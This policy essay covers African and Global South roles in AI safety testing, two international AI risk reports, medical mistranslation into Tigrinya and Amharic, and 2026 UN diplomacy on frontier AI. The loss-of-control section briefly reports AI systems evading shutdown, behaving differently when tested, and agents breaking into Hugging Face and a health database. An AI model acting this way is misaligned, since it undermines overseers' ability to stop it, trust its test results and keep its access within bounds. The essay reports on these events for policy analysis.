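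A smaller experiment found a clearer gap between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili, or 11 per cent. Like the models in the joint exercises, Llama 3.1 8B is now well behind the frontier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

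The evidence weakens Orembo's claim that safety tests seldom include African languages, at least for Swahili, but the claim still holds for nearly every other African language. The joint tests also covered everyday harms such as fraud and privacy breaches, and none of the three included biological weapons. But they did not cover surveillance, the right to appeal or exclusion from credit, so most of her argument is unaffected.

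### Who ran the tests

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, its team reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents needed. Among the institutes not leading the exercise, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the rules for grading.

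Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did. They distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, models and funds it needs. The table shows the number of exercises in which each institute had each role.

| Institute | Any recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
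| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", meaning that Kenyans supplied labour and content for a test that others controlled. The label is harsh, since Canada's role was similar and few people would call Canada exploited. They acknowledge that either country may have chosen to specialise, and that the reports may leave out some of the work. Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote the paper proposing an African safety institute, so they were not neutral, but readers can check their table against the published reports.

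No public document gives Kenya the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools it helped to build. So if a Nairobi hospital were considering a model released last month, Kenya's team could not count on the network to test it in Swahili.

### Why institutes concentrate on severe risks

The best argument for the institutes' priorities is that some AI companies voluntarily let them examine models before release, when finding a dangerous ability can still change the decision to release. Outsiders seldom get this access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, and none of those that measured model capabilities reported having it. Reporters, however, could investigate Kenya's insurance model after its launch. If an institute spent its time on work that journalists can do, the pre-release tests would go undone.

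The need for secrecy is another reason for government bodies to do this work. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold data that could help people misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this argument, along with advice from France's institute for evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. France's institute advises them to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper look is worthwhile.

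That rule does not always favour severe risks, because a light test in the local language could change which chatbot a ministry chooses for its clinics. Such work is not always expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors for a study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Researchers in Barcelona tested an AI system on ultrasound scans from five African countries using a single ordinary graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that the obstacle for the African hospitals in the Barcelona case was a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority rather than hardware.

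The institutes' priorities make sense as a division of labour only if someone else does the rest of the work, and in much of Africa nobody has that job.

### Three remedies

Orembo's own remedy is a regional safety institute operating through the AU. She thinks it is unrealistic for all 54 African countries to copy the British or Singaporean model, and that they should instead pool their experts and build on the AU's strategy. The institute would include civil society groups because they often hear about harms before officials do. Of the three remedies, this one comes closest to addressing the credit-scoring problem, since a regional body could examine how lenders use a model as well as how the model performs. It would still need money, computers and access to models, and companies have no obligation to grant that access.

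In 2026 several organisations took steps in this direction. After a session between President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi, Thigo said that Kenya would lead an African AI safety initiative (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). Eswatini launched a standards centre meant to make African businesses less dependent on external assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A new African AI council will advise governments on local languages, public participation and risks to democracy (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*). Advice and standards would help a regional testing body but cannot replace it.

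Expanding the network would bring in regions it now leaves out. It has no Latin American member, and it ran tests in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. New members might also question what "AI safety" means. In a panel recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies, who had served on the UN advisory body, wanted the term to cover control over local data and job losses in tourism and call centres.

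Kenya's experience suggests that membership in the network is not enough. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one group of tasks, get direct access to models and computing power, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tests. The network still had ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026.

The cheapest remedy is to include more local languages and settings in the shared tests, which could also help with severe risks. At the Brookings panel, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia that employ hundreds of thousands of people. He argued that tests of AI-assisted cybercrime would be more accurate if they drew on local knowledge of how such criminals work, and that safeguards must hold in the languages criminals could use to evade them. His example supports the claim that the two concerns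 complement each other, because the same Khmer or Burmese expertise would protect local users and improve a frontier test.

Progress on this was mixed. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. But *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during twelve kinds of routine work, such as taking on a new employee. The network also completed its first guide to good practice, and Singapore's institute wrote advice on testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. This advice is a move towards Orembo's position, though even a realistic test of a lender's software would not show whether a trader refused a loan has anywhere to complain.

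Kenya also acted on its own. In June 2026 the government set up a cabinet committee on AI whose tasks include safeguards, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September the government signed a declaration with the company on cooperation in research and responsible AI. If the agreement gave Kenya's testers direct access to models, which the joint exercises have not done, a company that Kenya might need to criticise would control that access.

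## Two international scientific reports on AI risk

A ministry that cannot test AI models can still read what researchers elsewhere have found. In 2026 two groups of experts summarised that research for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February and covers risks from general-purpose AI. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In July the Panel published a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

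### Who wrote the reports

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the Safety Report to give themselves a common body of evidence. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. The report lists 33 writers, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. None of the writers lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. One works for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation.

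Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members give only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues say that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, and they name 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 are the countries that signed at Bletchley, minus the United States and plus Mexico and New Zealand, so the list still largely follows the guest list Britain drew up for a summit on frontier AI more than two years earlier. Thirteen of the 29 are in the Global South, and three of those are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

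Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The writers decided which comments to use, so reviewers could object to the text but had no power to add a chapter.

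After a proposal by the UN advisory body, the General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and asked it for yearly assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Guterres recommended 40 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The vote count comes from *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* by Danish (2026) of the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries.

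Twenty of the Panel's 40 members come from the Global South, eight of them from African states. On the UN advisory body, 18 of 38 members came from the Global South, including six Africans. The Panel is also balanced between men and women, which matters because the experts in the Pulse Check differed more by gender than by region. The United Nations report gives each member's country but not their employer, so it does not show how many of the twenty work in the countries they are listed under.

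The Panel first met on 3 March and finished its report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Staff from UN agencies acted as rapporteurs. The members describe no outside review of their draft and promise wider consultation later. The Panel's membership was more representative than that of the other report's group, but its work was checked less, probably because it had so little time.

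Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work or contributed in kind. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. These ties are a reason to read the text carefully, but they do not show that a donor changed any of it.

### What the scope ruled out

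Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to frontier risks partly to leave the broader subjects to the UN Panel, and partly because they think careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is most limited. The Panel's mandate is much wider, with one large exception. The table shows where each group placed the main subjects.

| Subject | Safety Report, February | UN Panel, July |
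|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Listed as a gap in the evidence |
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Part of the chapter on security, with a two-page case study |
| Loss of control | Own section | Part of the sections on AI agents and security |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Own section | Own section, and much of the chapter on democracy |
| Jobs | Own section | Part of the chapter on the economy |
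| Bias and privacy | No section (covered in 2025) | Part of the section on human rights |
| Environment | No section (covered in 2025) | Part of the chapter on security |
| Failures in neglected languages | Listed among the limits of current systems | Part of two sections, with a case study |
| AI divide | No section | Own section |
| Armed conflict | No section | Outside the mandate |

The AU's strategy is a convenient standard for comparison because African officials drew up its list of ten risks. The Safety Report has sections relevant to at most three of them: jobs, disinformation and election manipulation. The Panel discusses eight. It mentions copyright only in passing, and indigenous knowledge only within a wider point about marginalised cultures.

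Military AI is the Panel's exception because the General Assembly limited its work to the non-military domain. The members therefore do not discuss autonomous weapons, and they leave out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. African and Latin American experts had given the use of AI in armed conflict their highest score in the Pulse Check. The Panel's 40 members, eight of them African, could not have written a section on it even if they had all wanted one. Governments set this limit in the mandate, so worry about runaway AI cannot explain the gap.

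The Panel's report also covers its wider range of topics in less depth. The Safety Report's risk chapter runs to 52 pages, while the Panel's whole main text is 36 pages, with two on culture, languages, AI companions and child safety. Researchers will find more about the evidence for claims about voice cloning or pathogens in the Safety Report, but for Tigrinya they will have to start with the Panel's footnotes.

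### Catastrophic outcomes and loss of control

Like the other report, the Panel's report covers catastrophic risk. In the executive summary, the members write that the gap between AI's improving capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They describe two ways this could happen. Private individuals without much skill could use AI to do serious damage, for example through cyberattacks or biotechnology. People could also lose control of highly autonomous systems, because nobody has reliable methods for keeping them under control.

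Most of the July evidence on losing control comes from laboratories. AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and some can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Panel concludes that a system under test may be able to manipulate the result. Countries that rely on foreign safety tests may therefore be relying on manipulated results.

The members are more cautious about biological weapons. They say AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues spend seven pages on the subject.

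Events overtook both reports. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Over the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. By then the Panel defined loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Its members did not predict a severe case, and the immediate lesson they drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected.

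### Antibiotics and insecticides

One of the Panel's examples of a deployment harm is mistranslation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. A sentence telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics came out as "You have been given intravenous insecticides".

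The underlying study, *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), used Google Translate to translate 500 English medical sentences each into Tigrinya and Amharic, Ethiopia's other large Semitic language. Half came from World Health Organization web pages and half from discharge notes written for emergency patients at a hospital in Boston. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much danger an error would pose to a patient. A physician who speaks both languages then checked their ratings.

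The Tigrinya translations consistently rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticide." One discharge note said that intravenous antibiotics had improved the patient's infection and that the patient was going home with oral antibiotics, but the translation told the patient to expect oral insecticide. The translation of a World Health Organization text on sexually transmitted infections named insecticide as the cure. The raters called both errors life-threatening.

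The Amharic translations were little better. "Apply gauze dressing" was translated as an instruction to wear gasoline cloth, and a phrase about weaning a patient off a medication as one about cutting off breasts. In one prescription, the translator left out the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose. Across both languages, 46.6 per cent of the discharge sentences and 38.5 per cent of the general health sentences failed to convey the original meaning.

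These percentages overstate how often the tool would fail on ordinary text, because Nigatu and colleagues wanted a varied collection of errors. They looked for sentences with many medical terms and made sure to include some whose meaning had changed a lot when translated back into English. They tested one translation tool on single sentences from one American hospital and did not follow any patients, so the danger is a physician's judgement of what could happen. The evidence on biological weapons is similar, since companies also rely on tests of what a model might help someone do. But doctors already use Google Translate with patients, and a faulty translation can cause harm without a malicious user.

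In their short account, the Panel's members introduce the case with a remark about generative AI and place it among Tigrinya speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, without mentioning Google Translate or Boston. A Tigrinya speaker in Boston could see the error in a discharge note, while someone in northern Ethiopia would be more likely to see it in online health advice.

Nigatu and colleagues also tried two fixes that don't change the translation system. They had a language model reword the English first, which corrected some ambiguous phrases and a confusion between pounds and kilograms. They also translated through Arabic, a related language with far more data, which corrected a sentence that had described a "progressing" disease as improving. Both methods reduced the number of life-threatening errors, but neither stopped the system from translating "antibiotic" as "insecticide", because it had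 no Tigrinya word for antibiotic. Rewording can even make this error more dangerous, since a clear instruction to take insecticide is easier to follow than a garbled one. Nigatu and colleagues suggest collecting translations of medical terms and training the system on them, which would be far cheaper than building a new model.

The Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes settings unless somebody has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture. A health ministry could write that requirement into its purchasing rules. The Safety Report lists weaker performance in languages with little digital presence among AI's current limitations, and the AU similarly listed poor local fit as an obstacle to adoption. Both classifications suggest that progress will solve the problem, but the Panel cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and neglected languages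 is not narrowing.

### The AI divide and the missing evidence

The Panel argues that, besides access to AI, a country needs computing infrastructure, skilled people and a government able to regulate what it buys. Without these three, it may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over the technology's standards, safeguards and local fit. The members add that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. They suggest national and regional safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes and pooled investment, and say the global fund Guterres proposed may help.

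The Panel writes that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, and credits the figure to the UN's trade and development agency. The UN advisory body had used the same number more narrowly, to count the countries that had joined none of seven selected processes outside the UN. All 118 belong to the General Assembly, which appointed the Panel.

The Panel's members acknowledge that studies of AI's economic effects come mostly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel compares American data, which show a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young workers in exposed occupations, with Danish data, which show almost no effect. Neither result helps much in predicting what will happen to a call-centre worker in Accra. The Panel warns that policy based on such evidence may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

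At the end of the report, the members list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological misuse, the environment and the global supply chain. The list leaves out the warning about the shortage of research from poorer countries and in other languages. The warning would be most useful there, because researchers and funders choosing what to study or fund are likely to start with that list, even though it gives only examples.

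### Do the two concerns compete?

In the text, the two mostly support each other. The Panel links them through the capacity to test AI systems. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose what to share with governments, and most countries cannot inspect the systems they depend on. A ministry with its own evaluators could check for both mistranslated prescriptions and dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The members also think the Global South is more exposed to malicious use because it has fewer means to resist it and recover. They note that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little data, and that safeguards designed elsewhere could miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

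The Panel's link between bias, deception and loss of control is weaker. It counts all three as failures of alignment, meaning that AI behaves in ways that depart from human goals, but not every kind of bias fits that definition. A credit model that rejects market traders may be doing what the lender wanted, in which case better alignment would not help the traders.

The concerns conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These models have large advantages for a poorer country, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to help with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their chapter on managing risk. A rule against releasing the most capable models openly would reduce the danger of misuse but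 deepen the dependence that the Panel warns about. The Panel says only that it is important to close the safety gap between open and closed models, which leaves governments to decide what to do until then.

The Panel covered the subjects that the Safety Report had dropped, but it also covered cyberattacks and loss of control, drawing partly on the Safety Report. These frontier risks therefore have two international assessments, while bias and language failures have only one, which is less detailed. This is modest evidence for crowding out, since the 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias before the Panel existed. However, the two reports together now offer more on languages and the AI divide than either edition of the Safety Report was designed to provide.

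The Panel also adopted the Safety Report's argument that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because those that act early may choose the wrong measures and those that wait for proof may act too late. The argument fits loss of control but not the Tigrinya case, where the researchers have proposed a remedy for a fault known since 2025 and nobody has a duty to fix it.

The co-chairs emphasised different concerns when they launched the report. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa said that humanity, on its present course, will fail to realise AI's potential gains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

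### What the South Centre's paper asked for

Danish published a list of requests to the Panel on 16 April, eleven weeks before the report came out. The South Centre published the paper with a note that it does not represent the institution's position, so these are one staff member's priorities for developing countries. The requests fall under three headings: the effects of AI, access to it, and its scattered governance. The table compares the main requests with the July text.

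| What Danish asked for | What the Panel wrote |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the value that AI companies draw from developing countries' data, and ways to keep more of it there | No estimate. The supply chain, including data collection, is on the list of evidence gaps |
| An account of who gains and who pays, and whether gains come from replacing workers | Calls distribution "the unresolved core question" and relies mostly on evidence from rich countries |
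| An assessment of how access to frontier models is changing | Describes developers restricting their strongest cybersecurity models to chosen partners, and expects national security to limit access to the most powerful models |
| A review of existing ways to share AI's benefits, and whether the world needs new ones | Mentions the proposed global fund and computing credits, without reviewing either |
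| An analysis of who is building and financing data centres, with guidance for countries that want their own | Gives figures on concentration and lists conditions for investment, such as reliable power |
| Guidance on technology transfer and skills | Suggests ways to train and keep talent, with nothing on technology transfer |
| A map of governance forums, showing who takes part and whether the Global South's priorities get a hearing | Names the forums and calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", but does not say who takes part in each |
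| A call for money and training so that developing countries can participate | Says that closing the gaps needs sustained investment in governments' capacity |

The Panel covered most of these subjects, but none of them fully. Three months was too short to estimate what data is worth, which would need new methods. The mandate also bars members from prescribing policy, which makes it hard for them to give guidance or campaign for funding. They could still have reviewed benefit-sharing schemes and recorded who sits in which forum, and both would have helped governments prepare for Geneva. Where the Panel's text overlaps with Danish's paper, the Panel may have reached the same subjects without reading it.

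Danish wants guardrails against harmful impacts but asks for no work on disinformation, surveillance, faulty medical advice or loss of control. Danish's priorities are income, infrastructure and a say in decisions. Had the Panel followed this list closely, it would probably have left the Tigrinya case out of the report. This fits the claim that the pursuit of access displaces both kinds of risk, although one paper by a development specialist is weak evidence.

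### Plans for 2027

The Panel must present its findings at every UN dialogue on AI governance. The next one is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Panel's members describe their July text as a baseline for the coming annual report. They plan structured consultations with other scientists, which could provide the outside review that the first report lacked.

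The Panel also plans shorter briefs on single subjects. The July list names the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible briefs on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It does not include languages, the AI divide or loss of control, though loss of control became the subject of the first brief in September because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Showing that this brief delayed the one on child safety would require evidence that the Panel had set a date for the child safety brief and missed it.

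The Panel could still add to this list, however. It has said it will take account of the Geneva dialogue and is ready to take on tasks from member states. A government that wants a brief on medical translation, or on who profits from its citizens' data, can ask for one.

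## What governments said at the UN in 2026

At the AI summits, governments mostly endorsed texts that a host had already drafted. In 2026 they made their own statements at the UN twice. In July their delegations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose agenda covered almost every AI issue except military use. In September their leaders came to New York during a debate over whether to slow frontier AI development. Both times, most speakers from the Global South asked for more access to AI and a say in its rules. They disagreed far more about whether anyone should limit AI.

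### The Geneva Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, after leaders had promised it in the Global Digital Compact. Governments and other groups use it to discuss cooperation and share experience, but they cannot adopt binding rules there. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. The meeting had four themes:

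- AI's opportunities, and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the AI divide, including skills, access and basic digital infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and ways to make national approaches compatible
- human rights, along with transparency, accountability and human oversight

The choice of themes affected what people could discuss together. In April, Tammsaar expected human rights to run through the whole agenda, while outside groups were asking for a separate theme, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The organisers did give human rights its own theme. They also put open-source software and open models under the AI divide, not safety, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates who wanted cheap models they could adapt therefore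 had good reason to attend different sessions from delegates who feared that criminals would strip out the safeguards.

The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the Dialogue's mandate, as it had from the scientific panel's. Delegates to the Dialogue, which is open to every government, therefore could not take up armed conflict, the top concern of African and Latin American experts in the Pulse Check. Guterres still called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

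Reports of attendance differ. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but that describes who was invited more accurately than who came. Even on the lowest count, more than 80 of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven processes sampled by the UN's advisers must have sent a delegation.

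The United Nations planned for up to two thematic discussions to run at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them when they overlapped. Tanner and colleagues report that more than one person at a closed seminar two weeks later thought the Geneva meeting had given Global South governments their first genuine opportunity to shape the direction of AI governance. Others at the seminar found the discussion abstract.

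The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some of the clearest evidence that consulting ministries produces different priorities from consulting people outside them. It does not show that poorer governments differed from richer ones, because Tanner and colleagues do not break down the governments' responses by region. "Safety" is also broad enough that a parent worried about a chatbot and a virologist worried about engineered pathogens could both have ranked it first.

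### The safety session

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology, co-chaired the session on safety with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. She argued in her opening remarks that computing power determines what counts as evidence, saying that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks anyone measures, which languages the tests cover and which institutions others trust to certify a system.

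Orembo made much the same argument about Africa that month, and Bogantes Zamora made it about Latin America, where tests would need to cover regional variants of Spanish, Portuguese, and Indigenous and Creole languages. She proposed that governments agree before the next Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in many languages. Later they could recognise one another's tests. If Guatemala accepted a test that Costa Rica had run on a hospital chatbot in Central American Spanish, one small team could protect patients in both countries.

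Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys explained why this would be hard. Infosys had tried to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks and found that the same word could refer to different duties. In one international standard, "transparency" means that a developer must be able to explain the model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A company could therefore comply with one and violate the other.

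Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that if governments do nothing about such differences, weaker states may have to adopt a dominant framework that ignores local conditions or risk losing access to data, trade and investment. Finlay wanted AI companies to disclose more and called for precautionary action on the most severe risks and on harms to the most vulnerable groups, such as children.

The organisers had combined safety with compatibility in one theme, and the opening speakers spent much of their time on compatibility. Bogantes Zamora and Gill came closest to discussing loss of control when they raised AI agents. Bogantes Zamora wanted governments to be able to trace what an agent does and on whose behalf, and to withdraw its permissions. None of the opening speakers discussed biological weapons.

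eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, records a related point by Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in Goa. She called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. A government short of inspectors cannot check a welfare algorithm or a frontier model, so money for inspectors would serve people worried about either.

### What the co-chairs recorded

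López and Tammsaar wrote a summary of the Dialogue that governments did not have to approve line by line. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two saw agreement emerging in four areas. The first was that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits. The third was that human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and that children in particular need protection from harm. The fourth was that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a place to cooperate.

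Safety was one of the four themes but is not one of the four areas of agreement. Only one part of the safety theme, making national approaches compatible, appears in them, under the point on cooperation. The areas of agreement are therefore closer to the governments' ranking than to everyone else's.

The co-chairs may have left safety out because delegates disagreed about it, not because they ignored it. A list of what everybody accepts will leave out even an urgent subject if a few powerful governments object. The United States would have made agreement difficult. It sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. But Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, as Finlay recalled the next morning.

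Deployment harms received slightly more attention, but only in general terms. The co-chairs highlighted harm to children, on which Guterres had proposed a pledge. Their points of agreement do not mention surveillance, wrongful exclusion from services or disinformation. Five civil society coalitions published their own account of the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

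The AI divide was clearly the top priority. The co-chairs distinguished capacity from access, as the Panel had, and so did the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its seven requests included that developing countries control the use of their national data, get help with financing, including through the proposed global fund, and have a real role in designing safety approaches and evaluations. They also included open-source AI and a requirement that rich countries share technology.

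That last request goes further than Danish's April paper, which the Centre had published. The July statement did not name surveillance, faulty medical advice or loss of control either, though it mentioned unequal effects on workers. But a government with a real part in designing evaluations could add tests for any of these risks.

### Frontier AI reaches the Security Council

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Guterres had named runaway AI, climate change and growing inequality as three existential threats. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an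 OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database.

France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, called a briefing for 23 September, the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives from three leading companies addressed the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to cooperate.

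Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". The United States had nevertheless made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center describes as one of three levels at which governance was developing, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes. Other governments therefore had reason to fear that the decisions would be made elsewhere.

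### The appeal by Finland and Norway

Two days before the Council met, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal, published in full as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Although many people discussed it as part of the debate on slowing AI down, the leaders did not ask for a pause. They made three requests:

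- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

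The third request again raises the question of an international agency, which the UN advisory body had set aside in 2024. But the leaders proposed only to explore the idea of an institution, and the powers they described do not include enforcement.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Six of them came from the Global South: William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. This count excludes Türkiye, whose foreign minister also signed, because the UN places it in the Western European and Others Group. No leader from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch.

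The appeal stayed open for others to join. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 signatories a day later. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United States and China had still not joined. Few of the signatories could impose the tests they were asking for, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese.

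The leaders did address access. They wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and their second request would help governments that cannot evaluate AI themselves. But they offered access only to evaluation, not to computing power or the models, and did not say where the money would come from. Leaders who joined later also endorsed a finished text, the pattern Okolo and Raji had criticised at the summits.

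### How eight governments answered

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from the September speeches. The table uses those passages, press reports and the signatures on the appeal to sort eight Global South governments by their position on limiting frontier AI.

| Position | Government | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Support for limits | South Africa | President signed the appeal |
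| Support, with conditions on access | Pakistan | Took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned against "gatekeeping" |
| Rejection | Nigeria | Refused to yield to "paranoia" |
| Rejection | Argentina | Promised not to regulate in advance |
| No stated view on catastrophic risk | Bangladesh | Spoke about the AI divide, technology transfer and skills |
| No stated view on catastrophic risk | Barbados | Spoke about every state's right to shape the rules |
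| No stated view on catastrophic risk | DR Congo | Spoke about the AI divide, funding and minerals |
| No stated view on catastrophic risk | India | Spoke about each nation's right to develop its own models |

The last category covers governments that did not take a side in the best-known passages of their speeches. Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from most speeches, so a government in this group may have mentioned catastrophic risk elsewhere in the same speech. India, for example, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm.

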